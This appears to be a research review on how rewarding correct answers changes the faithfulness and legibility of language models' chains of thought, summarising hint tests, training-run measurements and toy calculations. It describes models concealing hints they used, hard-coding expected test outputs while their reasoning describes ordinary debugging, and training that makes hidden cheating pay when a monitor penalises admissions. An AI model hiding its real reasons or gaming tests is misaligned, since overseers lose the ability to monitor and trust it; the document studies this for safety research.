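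ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and E is the average over the outputs of the model before the update. The new average is E[ω × (s + Δs)] and the old one is E[s]. Because the average of ω is 1, the difference between E[ω × s] and E[s] is the covariance of ω and s. Biologists call this result the Price equation and use it to calculate how a trait changes from one generation to the next.

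The covariance is the selection term, which covers changes in how often the model produces outputs with the trait. The other part, the transmission term, covers changes in the score of an unchanged output.

For a trait that an output either has or lacks, the selection term becomes

p × (1 − p) × (ω₁ − ω₀)

where p is the share of outputs with the trait, and ω₁ and ω₀ are the average values of ω with and without it. To get from here to a prediction, researchers need to know how the reward affects ω. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) gives an approximation for a single update, in which the change in a trait is the learning rate η times the trait's covariance with the reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this gives

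ΔT ≈ η × p × (1 − p) × (accuracy with the trait − accuracy without it)

The next table applies the formula to the trait "mentions the factor that the secret rule depends on", using invented figures and η = 0.5.

| Situation | Share that mention it | Accuracy if mentioned | Accuracy if not | Change in one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible rule, early in training | 20% | 90% | 50% | +3.2 points |
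| Reversed rule, early in training | 20% | 30% | 50% | −1.6 points |
| Sensible rule, after the model has learned it silently | 40% | 95% | 95% | 0 |

The same formula covers the necessity argument. If the model can't do a task silently, its accuracy without useful written steps stays near zero, so the gap in the last bracket stays wide and selection keeps favouring useful steps. The vestigial reasoning argument describes what happens when the gap closes. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how quickly the model becomes as accurate silently as it is with written steps, which is likely to differ from task to task.

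The factor p × (1 − p) also matters for a model whose reasoning has had process supervision. It is zero when p is 0 or 1, so selection can't spread a trait that no attempt shows or remove one that every attempt shows. If supervised fine-tuning made a model state its reasons in every attempt, there would be no silent attempts for outcome training to reinforce, but there would be some if the model stated its reasons in only 99% of attempts.

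Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, where they could calculate every term exactly. They kept the reward the same but varied both how common an unrewarded trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good actions. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, as the equation requires.

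They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in the prompt. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates with 16 questions and eight responses per question, or 12,800 attempts. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation, presumably because copying had brought more reward than calculating. The equation's estimates closely tracked this change.

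That result does more to confirm that the method can account for a change afterward than to show that it can predict one, because the researchers needed the model from after each update to calculate ω. The model answered with a single letter, so the experiment didn't involve a chain of thought.

Faithfulness raises a further difficulty because it depends on how the model decides as well as what it writes. Imagine a loan model that decides by income and writes about income. If training leads it to decide by nationality while it continues to write the same sentences about income, those sentences become unfaithful. The selection term is then zero, and the whole loss is in the transmission term. In their language-model experiments, Soubki and colleagues kept the transmission term at zero by measuring either properties of the text or internal signals from layers they had frozen. Their results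 therefore support using the equation to study whether a model mentions something, but leave open how well it would work for studying whether the mention is true.

### How much depends on the starting model

Many training recipes penalise drift from a reference model, and this makes it possible to calculate where training would end up if it ran to completion. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* uses the standard result:

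final probability of an output ∝ reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. Two outputs with the same reward get multiplied by the same number, so their ratio stays what it was in the reference model. Take a single question on which 20% of attempts mention the deciding factor and are right 90% of the time, while the other 80% are right 50% of the time. Right answers with a mention make up 18% of all attempts, and right answers without one make up 40%. With a light penalty, wrong answers almost vanish and these two groups keep their proportions, so the share that mention the factor rises from 20% to 31% and stops there. Faithfulness would level off even if the model never learned to do the task silently.

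Actual training probably won't keep the ratio constant. Suppose a toy model has one adjustable parameter for each output, and 30% of its attempts are right and state the reason, 10% are right and don't, and 60% are wrong. The standard policy-gradient update moves each parameter in proportion to the output's current probability, so the more common kind of right answer gains more. With a learning rate of 1, a single update raises the ratio from 3 to about 3.4, although both kinds earn the same reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* discusses such rich-get-richer dynamics as one way that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning could shape the outcome of later reinforcement learning. If so, examples of open reasoning might have a lasting effect, because they determine which kind of right answer is more common when outcome training starts. If most right answers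 were unfaithful at that point, training would increase the unfaithful share instead.

However, supervised habits don't always last. *PRIOR* (2026) studied models that had learned to call external tools from examples with fewer or more calls each, then gave them all the same outcome-only training. The models ended with similar accuracy when tools were available, from 66.2% to 67.7%, but used the tools very differently. Those that had seen more calls weren't more likely to keep using tools, but when they did, they still made more calls. The paper interprets this as a tendency of outcome training to drop tool habits that are poorly matched to success on the task. Stating one's reasons is a different kind of habit from calling a tool, but outcome training could also weaken it wherever it doesn't help the model get the answer right.

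### The dispute over rewarding both steps and answers

Developers could reward the reasoning as well as the answer, but researchers disagree about whether this is safer. Supporters of rewarding the reasoning, which is called process supervision, argue that it reinforces methods people have approved, whereas an outcome reward reinforces any method that works. Critics argue that combining the two rewards can be worse than using an outcome reward alone, because training still reinforces whatever works and now also reinforces reasoning that looks good.

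Suppose a coding model can try to solve a task honestly, which succeeds 40% of the time, or cheat, which always passes the tests. A monitor takes away one point if the reasoning mentions cheating. The average rewards are:

| Attempt | Outcome reward alone | Monitor's penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and admits it | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cheats without admitting it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

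The outcome reward alone favours cheating whether or not the model admits it, and the penalty alone gives the model no reason to cheat. Hidden cheating becomes the single best strategy only when the two are combined.

The result depends on what the step reward measures. If a scorer instead adds one point for reasoning that contains a sound solution, an honest attempt can average 1.4, while a cheating attempt with no real solution gets 1. Honesty then earns more reward, unless the model can attach a fake solution that the scorer accepts, which would earn 2. The critics have a good case against penalising text for sounding bad, but it doesn't apply to every step reward. The others depend mainly on whether the scorer can distinguish real reasoning from a convincing imitation, even after the model has had thousands of attempts at fooling it.

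How developers combine the rewards also matters. *RightDiff* (2026) trained models to judge which of two responses was better and explain why. When the researchers simply added the reward for the explanation to the reward for the choice, the model could earn reward for a plausible explanation even when it chose the wrong response, and it made more choices that its explanation didn't support.

Even without any outcome reward, a model trained with process supervision can learn to write one step in a way that raises the score of a later one, unless training reinforces each step without regard to what follows. Critics also doubt that such a model could compete with one trained on results. Supporters reply that judging a step is easier than producing it, so the model could still surpass its teacher. One compromise is to leave the model's private reasoning unscored and apply the step reward only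 to a separate explanation it writes afterwards.

The disagreement is partly about whether to protect faithfulness or legibility. An outcome reward can favour faithful reasoning by rewarding the model for using what it has written, but it can also make that reasoning less legible by favouring methods that people don't recognise. A step reward can keep the text legible while weakening its connection to the answer.

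### Four curves that training could produce

The same training run could produce different curves on different tests. If the loan model continued to mention nationality but no longer needed to, its score on a hint test would hold steady while its CIR fell. For any one measure plotted against the amount of outcome training, the arguments predict four main shapes:

- The curve is flat if faithful and unfaithful reasoning lead to right answers equally often, or if nearly every attempt is already faithful and selection has little to work on.
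- It rises to a plateau if stating the real reason helps at first. The rise ends when the model can do the task equally well in silence, or when there are few wrong answers left to eliminate.
- It declines steadily if the model comes to rely more and more on cues that it doesn't write down. In *RightDiff*, a judge rewarded only for its verdicts earned about as much outcome reward as one that was also rewarded for its explanations, but the score for its explanations fell throughout the 200 training steps. The researchers concluded that it was guessing from surface features instead of comparing the responses carefully.
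- It drops suddenly if a rare but more successful way of reasoning takes over. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of an unfaithful strategy by 1.05. From one attempt in a million, the strategy needs about 240 updates to reach 10% of attempts, but only 90 more to reach 90%, and a researcher who saved few checkpoints would see a jump. The strategy also has to turn up before training can reinforce it. At one in a million, it would appear about five times in a run as long as R1-Zero's and probably never in one of Yu and colleagues' runs. *Physics of RL* finds a comparable threshold in a toy model of reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about how to obtain reward. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates.

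## What happens to stated reasoning as reward for correct answers accumulates?

When researchers follow one model through training that rewards correct answers, its stated reasoning usually reveals somewhat more of what influenced the answer, then stops improving. In at least one mathematics run, it revealed less instead. There is less evidence on readability, but in the clearest experiment, people found a model's solutions harder to check after training. Most of the widely quoted figures compare finished models, which differ in much more than the amount of outcome training.

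### How often finished models admit to using a hint

The best-known figures come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 questions that contained hints to the answer. Some hints were neutral, such as a professor's opinion or a line of metadata. In one of the more worrying hints, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave it the answer and left it to decide whether to use it.

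Across all hint types, when the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the class of hints that included the unauthorised access message, however, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average, so the models weren't leaving hints out to save space. Faithfulness tended to be lower on harder questions.

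Other studies of finished models report very different rates. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 and two other reasoning models acknowledged hints much more often than ordinary models did. This is limited evidence that outcome training helps because, as *Lie to Me* points out, they tested only hints that appealed to someone's opinion, on one set of questions. Cornish and Rogers, in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave R1 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but acknowledged fewer than 2% of helpful ones. R1's acknowledgment rate can therefore differ by more than 90 percentage points between hints, even with the same training.

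These comparisons show that a heavily trained model still omits a great deal, but not how much of the omission comes from outcome training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 had different pretraining, supervised examples and rewards. Comparing a reasoning model with its ordinary counterpart removes some of those differences, but it doesn't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of reinforcement learning. It also gives only two points, which could fit a steady rise, a rise to a plateau or a rise followed by a fall.

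Whether faithfulness appears to rise or fall can also depend on the test. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), a study of models that judge image quality, cites work in which models became less likely to follow a corrupted reasoning step after post-training for reasoning, which suggests lower faithfulness. The hint tests by Chua and Evans suggested higher faithfulness.

### Admission rates during training

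Anthropic's researchers also measured faithfulness at several points in one training run, in which they rewarded an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for correct answers to difficult math and coding problems. They had noticed that unfaithful chains of thought rarely helped the models reach their answers, and guessed that harder tasks would make a model rely more on its reasoning and so reveal more of it.

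The early results fit the guess. Faithfulness rose by a relative 63% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, despite much more training. If the relative gains are measured from the start of training to the plateau, faithfulness started at about 17% on MMLU and 14% on GPQA and rose by roughly 11 and 6 percentage points.

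At a rate of 28%, p × (1 − p) is 0.20, close to its maximum of 0.25, so a shortage of variety for training to select from doesn't explain the plateau. The plateau more likely occurred because mentioning hints never earned reward directly, since the hints were in the evaluation and not in the mathematics and coding problems. The early rise would then be a side effect of some broader habit, such as writing down more of what the model was considering, which eventually stopped increasing reward, as in the loan task. Anthropic adds that its test questions weren't hard enough to require written reasoning, so models might reveal more on tasks that do require it.

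In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested how general the early rise is. They trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for 800 steps on several kinds of question, rewarding only accuracy and correct formatting. Both models had already learned from long written examples of reasoning. A third model monitored them at successive checkpoints, mostly on questions with hints. The table gives changes in g-mean², averaged over the two models and over tests of science, code and general knowledge.

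| Training questions | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain came early in every row, as in Anthropic's run. But the first column shows the best checkpoint, and picking the best of several noisy measurements produces an apparent gain even if nothing has changed. With three checkpoints and a random error of 0.05 in each, the best would be about 0.04 too high on average. That could account for much of the science result but not for the larger gains. The averages also include some losses. Training Qwen3-4B on science made it slightly less monitorable on science questions, and much less so on code and on a test for deliberate underperformance.

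The type of training question mattered at least as much as the number of steps. The researchers trained the smaller model for 400 steps on mathematics problems of different difficulty. Its average g-mean² was 0.39 after easy problems, which it had solved in at least half of 16 attempts, but only 0.21 after hard ones. Anthropic's team had expected harder tasks to have the opposite effect. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the model solved too few of the hard problems to learn much, in which case the 400 steps amounted to less training. Raising the limit on the model's output during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens also reduced the score, from 0.36 to 0.29, even though accuracy improved slightly.

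A plateau isn't always permanent. Xiong and colleagues trained each model for 600 steps on everything except instruction following, then for 600 steps on instruction following alone. Qwen3-4B peaked at 0.639, compared with 0.542 when trained without instruction-following questions. The smaller model peaked at 0.566, compared with 0.420. The two-stage models trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800, but the extra steps are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because gains on the other questions had already slowed.

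It is less clear what improved. At checkpoints with higher scores, the models tended to attend more to the question and less to the reasoning when they answered. The hint is part of the question, so a model could get better at repeating hints without relying more on its chain of thought. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability", so they also tested whether the answer changed to match when they swapped the conclusion at the end of a chain. For Qwen3-4B, the two measures rose and fell together on most tasks, which makes its gains more credible. They did so less consistently for the smaller model.

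Their analysis also linked monitorability to less varied output. On medical questions, the smaller model's monitorability score had a correlation of about −0.82 with the entropy (variety) of its responses. This fits the idea that training concentrates a model's output on a few successful patterns of reasoning, some of which are easier to monitor.

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 math problems without hints, using 4,096 attempts per step. At successive checkpoints, they tested the model on 1,000 other problems with wrong hints added. Among the responses that followed a hint, the share that openly acknowledged it fell as training went on, and so did the share that reflected it implicitly.

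The researchers trained another copy of the model with the same reward but a modified update, called CoT Gradient, in which only positions in the chain of thought contributed directly to parameter changes. The share of hint-following responses that implicitly reflected the hint rose to about 90%, and explicit acknowledgements held steady. The two copies were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints at similar rates. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't make the decline inevitable, and how the reward changes the parameters can matter more than the amount of reward.

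Several differences could explain why this curve fell when those of Xiong and colleagues mostly rose. Jia and colleagues tested the model on the same kind of problem it was trained on, and they counted only acknowledgements, whereas g-mean² also gives credit for avoiding false alarms. They also started with an ordinary chat model, while Xiong and colleagues started with models that had learned from long written reasoning. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

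### When a shortcut leads to the reward

Anthropic's team ran a separate experiment in which following a wrong hint earned the reward. Claude 3.7 Sonnet learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the training environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Instead, it often argued for the wrong answer. For example, when a medical question asked which of four things increases cancer risk and a hint pointed to fish, the model wrote a long case for fish without mentioning the hint. In other chains of thought, it reached the right answer and then switched to the rewarded one without justification.

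These final rates don't show that training taught the model to conceal the exploit. Because the reward ignored the chain of thought, training could make the exploit more common without changing how often the model admitted to using it. If Claude rarely mentioned such hints at the start, one would expect a rate below 2%.

A chain of thought that omits the hint may still show its effects. Zaman and Srivastava describe a model that, when given a hint, reinterpreted "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be free of obstructions. A careful reader could notice that the argument was strained without learning what had caused it.

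A model can come to rely on a shortcut even when it is rewarded only for correct answers. Jia and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Accuracy levelled off near 75%, the score the model could get by copying the guess. The model followed wrong guesses more and more often, but still mentioned the guess only rarely and erratically. When the researchers changed the guess in either the prompt or the chain of thought, they found that the answer depended increasingly on the prompt, so the model had learned to take the number directly from the question.

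Their coding experiment rewarded two larger Gemma models for passing a set of visible tests. The smaller model soon passed nearly all of them but only about 32% of the hidden tests, because many of its programs just listed the expected answers. Its reasoning described ordinary debugging and almost never included the list. According to a language-model judge, disclosure of cheating fell rapidly during training, even when counting only the programs that cheated. This counts against the prediction that the disclosure rate would stay the same. However, the early rates probably rest on few cases, because cheating was less common then.

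### Reasoning that no longer affects the answer

Outcome rewards can also make a model keep writing after it has found its answer. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards for correctness and format. As accuracy rose, the model increasingly repeated its answer and made redundant checks. Across multiple attempts at the same question, it repeated its answer more often in the successful attempts than in the failed ones. GRPO would therefore reinforce the repetition even if it contributed nothing.

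Checking that never changes the answer lowers a chain's measured faithfulness, because tests that cut the chain at every point average over its whole length. If a 500-token chain has a CIR of 0.4 and training adds another 500 tokens of such checking, the score falls to 0.2, although the first 500 tokens matter as much as before. A reader who sees only the average could mistake longer checking for weaker reasoning.

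Researchers sometimes use "faithfulness decay" for a similar effect within a single chain of thought. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted individual steps and measured how much the model's confidence in the right answer dropped. Across three models, steps beyond about 70–85% of the way through the chain had little effect on the answer or made it worse. They varied the position of the corrupted step but not the amount of training, so their result isn't evidence that faithfulness decays as outcome rewards accumulate.

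Training can remove stated reasons altogether, even early in a run. *RAGEN* (2025) trained models to act over several turns, including in a game with two options called Dragon and Phoenix. Before training, the model wrote varied hypotheses about which to choose. By step 150, it wrote nearly the same sentence each time, choosing Dragon without giving a reason. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

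### Can people still follow the reasoning?

Concern about readability predates today's reasoning models. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) lightly fine-tuned a GPT-4-family model on mathematics, including human-written proofs, then rewarded it only for correct answers to grade-school problems. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. The solutions came from the start of the reward training and from after 3,000 and 7,000 steps.

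The contractors judged the initial solutions reliably but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's. Its solutions were longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training they were largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still correct. Legibility fell most on questions that the model could not reliably solve, where readers most need to check the solutions. The 45-second time limit probably exaggerates the problem, since longer solutions are harder to judge quickly even if they are clear. The experiment measured only legibility, not faithfulness.

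Kirchner and colleagues then added a reward for convincing a smaller model that was learning to detect wrong solutions. The resulting solutions were as legible as the original ones and much more often correct, but less often correct than those of the model rewarded for correctness alone. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), a later study of 14 models, suggested that illegibility was already common in released models. For R1, the main test used 100 GPQA questions without their answer choices, with three attempts at each. GPT-4o graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text. R1 (average score 4.30), R1-Zero (4.59) and Alibaba's QwQ (3.78) often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent final answer. Claude models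 were more legible. Larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones in the same family, and reasoning tended to become less legible on harder questions.

The study also tested whether the strange text was useful by cutting the reasoning off where it became illegible and making the model answer. Accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests that the rest of the chain helped the models, though the cut could also have removed readable reasoning that came later.

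Much of the R1 result was an artefact. The study had accessed R1 through OpenRouter, which passes requests to other companies, and the requests had gone to a host called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the test in 2026 with a different host, Novita.

| R1 on the same 100 questions | Targon (original) | Novita (repeat) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
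| Chains scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Novita's better accuracy suggests that it was running R1 properly and Targon was not. The study's author found this convincing and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but still thought that illegible text might help a model more than stopping early would, even if clear reasoning would help it more. The repeat test supports only the claim that clear reasoning helps more. On the questions where Targon's chains had been least legible, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. In another test by the author, with 100 attempts at each question, legibility had little overall relationship to correctness.

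The grading was imperfect too. The author had heard that GPT-4o gave some high scores to reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports that illegible reasoning was difficult to reproduce in open models, and warns about relying on language models to detect it.

### Why reasoning might become illegible

Faulty hosting can't explain all the unintelligible reasoning, because OpenAI's own o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The study of 14 models lists three possible causes: hidden messages in the text, leftover tokens that no longer do anything, and accidents of training. Commenters on the blog post *The unintelligibility is ours* debated others, including gradual drift from ordinary English and shorthand encouraged by length penalties.

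Participants in that discussion mainly disagreed about why some models' reasoning stays readable. Nostalgebraist suggested that starting reinforcement learning with a readable style may be enough to keep the reasoning readable. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research argued that outcome training causes meanings to drift unless developers intervene, and that they had probably done so with the readable models. Anthropic's models are poor evidence for either side because, according to the discussion, Anthropic trained their reasoning text directly until Claude 4.5, and later models learned from the earlier ones' reasoning.

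Nostalgebraist objected that if hidden intervention can explain every readable model, no observation could count against Schoen's view. This is a fair objection to arguments from finished models, but the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues avoids it. They knew what the reward was and began with a model trained on human-written mathematics, yet its solutions still became unintelligible. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model might have kept them readable.

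Outcome training may not have caused the strangest parts of o3's reasoning. Schoen reported that copies of o3 from before its safety training rarely repeated nonsense, though the meanings of their words had already begun to drift. The later supervised training on safety examples seems to have produced most of the repetition, so judging outcome rewards by the released model alone would overstate their effect.

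Strange text can still be informative. A commenter on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* points out that o3 scored as more monitorable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenAI's own comparison, even though Claude's prose was much cleaner. But OpenAI found that by the end of o3's capability training, some of o3's reasoning about tests and rewards was so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was being evaluated.

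## Does reasoning that was supervised first hold up better?

Giving a model a few worked examples before outcome training can make its answers depend more on its reasoning. This effect lasted to the end of the short training runs in which researchers tested it. The most direct evidence comes from small models on eight kinds of puzzle. The examples seem to help mainly by teaching a written method that works better than answering without written reasoning, so the benefit may fade once a model no longer needs the method. The evidence that a supervised start makes a model more likely to mention hidden influences on its answers is much weaker.

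### Outcome training without worked examples

Yu and colleagues started with instruction-tuned models, which had been trained to follow directions but not to write out reasoning before each answer. They trained the main one, Qwen2.5-3B, separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can grade. They chose tasks the model could already sometimes solve, so that it had successes to learn from.

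CIR, which measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning, fell on 19 of the 40 tasks. SR, which measures whether another model can reach the answer from the reasoning alone, fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so the model would have given nearly the same answer with most of its reasoning missing.

The changes in the text varied by task. On a geometry task, the model learned to write out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines meet. On a task of flipping and cropping grids of numbers, it got more answers right while its reasoning shrank to a summary of the instructions. A Llama model trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its prompt.

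The researchers checked whether such reasoning helped by training a second set of models to answer immediately, with the same rewards and settings. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended training below 0.15, the models that answered immediately were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned first were 18 points more accurate. Low scores therefore occurred mostly on tasks that the model could learn to do without reasoning first, as the vestigial reasoning argument predicts.

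CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller improvements. Across all 40 tasks, gains in accuracy had a correlation of 0.57 with gains in SR but only 0.17 with gains in CIR, and the weaker correlation could easily be due to chance. But 50 points isn't a fixed threshold, because both measures also rose when training on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, improved accuracy by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

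Higher scores don't guarantee sound reasoning. In the paper's example from the MATH run, the model has to find the area of a region that is a tilted square. After training, it describes the region as a triangle with the wrong corners, calculates the triangle's area and gets 4.5, which happens to be right. A chain like this can score well on both measures because neither requires the steps to be valid.

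Model size also mattered. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, most tasks finished with low CIR and SR. With the 7-billion-parameter model, SR generally rose, but CIR still finished near zero on some tasks. So the larger model's reasoning was often easier to check, even on tasks where its answers didn't depend on it.

### A more favourable result from the same model

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, also applied outcome training to the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B but reached a much more positive conclusion. They tested whether the model's accuracy changed when they replaced its reasoning with random reasoning, and when they added a wrong suggestion to the question. They counted a task as ideal if only the change to the reasoning had a statistically significant effect. The number of ideal tasks rose from one of six before training to two after 200 steps,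 three after 1,000 and four after 2,000.

Most of that improvement came from the suggestion influencing answers less. Replacing the reasoning had 61.2% of its maximum possible effect before training and 58.7% afterward, so the answers did not become more dependent on the reasoning. This is close to what Yu and colleagues found. The count also turns a continuous effect into a pass or fail, which can hide changes in the wrong direction. Addition problems failed throughout, but the suggestion's effect on them grew from 7.2% to 20.4%.

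The training questions may explain some of the remaining difference. Fu and colleagues trained on a broad set of mathematics problems and tested mostly on other tasks, whereas Yu and colleagues trained each model on thousands of versions of one puzzle. A model that sees only one kind of puzzle has more opportunity to learn a shortcut for it.

Fu and colleagues also ran the same training from the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, which had no instruction tuning. Its number of ideal tasks rose from zero to one, fell back to zero, and reached two after 2,000 steps. The instruction-tuned version improved more steadily and finished with four out of six. This is only weak evidence that a supervised start helps, because instruction tuning teaches much more than reasoning and a difference of two tasks could be chance.

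### Adding worked examples first

Yu and colleagues' next experiment changed the starting point while keeping the tasks the same. They took eight tasks on which CIR and SR had finished close to zero, including grid rotation, counting binary digits, small sudokus and problems from the board game Go. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote step-by-step solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of them. They trained it only on the reasoning and left out the final answers, so that it would learn how to approach the task instead of learning the answers directly. Ordinary outcome training followed. The approximate scores at the end were:

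| Worked examples | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Without examples, CIR fell from about 0.1 and SR from about 0.2 early in outcome training, and both stayed low. With examples, both scores rose during outcome training. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples but reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. The smaller Qwen model showed a similar pattern with 8 or 64 examples.

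The equation for how habits spread suggests why so few examples could matter. Suppose detailed working leads to the right answer 60% of the time and vague working 30% of the time, with a learning rate of 0.5. If only 1% of attempts contain detailed working, one update raises that share by about 0.15 percentage points. If worked examples have raised the share to 30%, the same update adds about 3.2 percentage points. Outcome training can then reinforce a method that would otherwise rarely appear in the attempts.

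Some of the rise in SR came from the experiment's design. The researchers had told o3-mini to make sure a verifier could follow its reasoning and reach the same answer, which is almost exactly what SR tests. They also picked the eight tasks because the scores were low. If the line for zero examples reuses the original runs, bad luck in those runs would make the examples look more helpful than they were. But bad luck is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 0.1 to 0.75. The researchers also didn't directly ask o3-mini for high CIR.

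Another possibility is that any fine-tuning on the task would have helped. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Llama3.2-3B on the same 43,500 mathematics problems, one on full reasoning and the other only on final solutions. Both copies then went through reinforcement learning with poor supervision, such as only eight training problems or answer keys that were 70% wrong. While the reward was still rising, the copy trained on full reasoning more often gave reasoning that supported its answer, according to a language-model judge.

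This suggests that the reasoning in the examples helped. However, the judge checked whether the text justified the answer, not whether the text had produced the answer. A model that has learned to leave out its reasoning will do worse on that test. The copy with full reasoning was also fine-tuned on about a billion tokens, compared with 270 million for the other.

In the same study, Rahman and colleagues trained the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama model, without such a start, on just eight mathematics problems. Its training reward nearly reached its maximum after 55 steps, compared with 302 for a Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining. Llama's written reasoning often failed to support its correct answers, and the researchers concluded that it was memorising the answers. Eight answers are easy to memorise, so the model could earn the reward with little reasoning.

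But imitating good reasoning doesn't always produce reasoning that affects the answer. Fu and colleagues compared an instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version of the same base model trained on R1's reasoning. The R1-trained version was more accurate, but each model had three ideal tasks out of six. In a separate test on smaller models, irrelevant numbers in a problem misled models trained by imitation more than models trained with outcome rewards. Further outcome training reduced this weakness but left much of it in place, so a supervised start can have lasting bad effects as well as good ones.

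### Rewarding dependence on the reasoning

Worked examples require a stronger model or a person to write them. Yu and colleagues also tried adding either CIR or SR to the outcome reward, with no examples:

reward = outcome reward + weight × score

A weight of 1 gave the best balance. Training on either score generally raised the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same. The stricter version of SR, which ignores restatements of the question, rose too.

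Any loss of accuracy seems to be temporary. One of the original runs ended slightly behind ordinary outcome training, so the researchers repeated the CIR version three more times with a weight of 0.8. The models trained only on outcomes were ahead at step 30, but the final accuracies were similar. The researchers did not repeat the SR version because it requires paid calls to another model for every attempt. On tasks where the starting model almost never succeeded, neither score reliably improved accuracy, since the extra reward contains no information about how to solve the task.

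Rewarding CIR favours any text that the answer depends on, even if the text is nonsense. On a question about the fewest swaps needed to make a short string of ones and zeros alternate, the model trained on CIR filled two lists with seemingly arbitrary numbers and answered 557. Its answer may well have depended on those lists, but a reader would learn from them only that the model was making things up. That is useful to know, but a much weaker result than sound reasoning.

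### Following OLMo 3 through its training

Large models usually go through more training stages than the models in these experiments. The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints from each stage of its OLMo 3 models, so outsiders can compare them. OLMo 3 goes through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), and finally RLVR. DPO uses pairs of responses to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

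In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) gave a hint test to four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They used 100 multiple-choice questions that every checkpoint answered correctly at least half the time, planted a wrong answer in a block of metadata and sampled 20 responses to each question. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the planted answer. The last two columns subtract the rate at which the model chose the same option without a hint.

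| Stage | Followed hint | Of those, concealed it | Net following with reasoning | Net following without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 11% | 78% | 4% | 11% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19% | 43% | 19% | 30% |
| DPO | 15% | 57% | 11% | 9% |
| RLVR | 10% | 51% | 7% | 19% |

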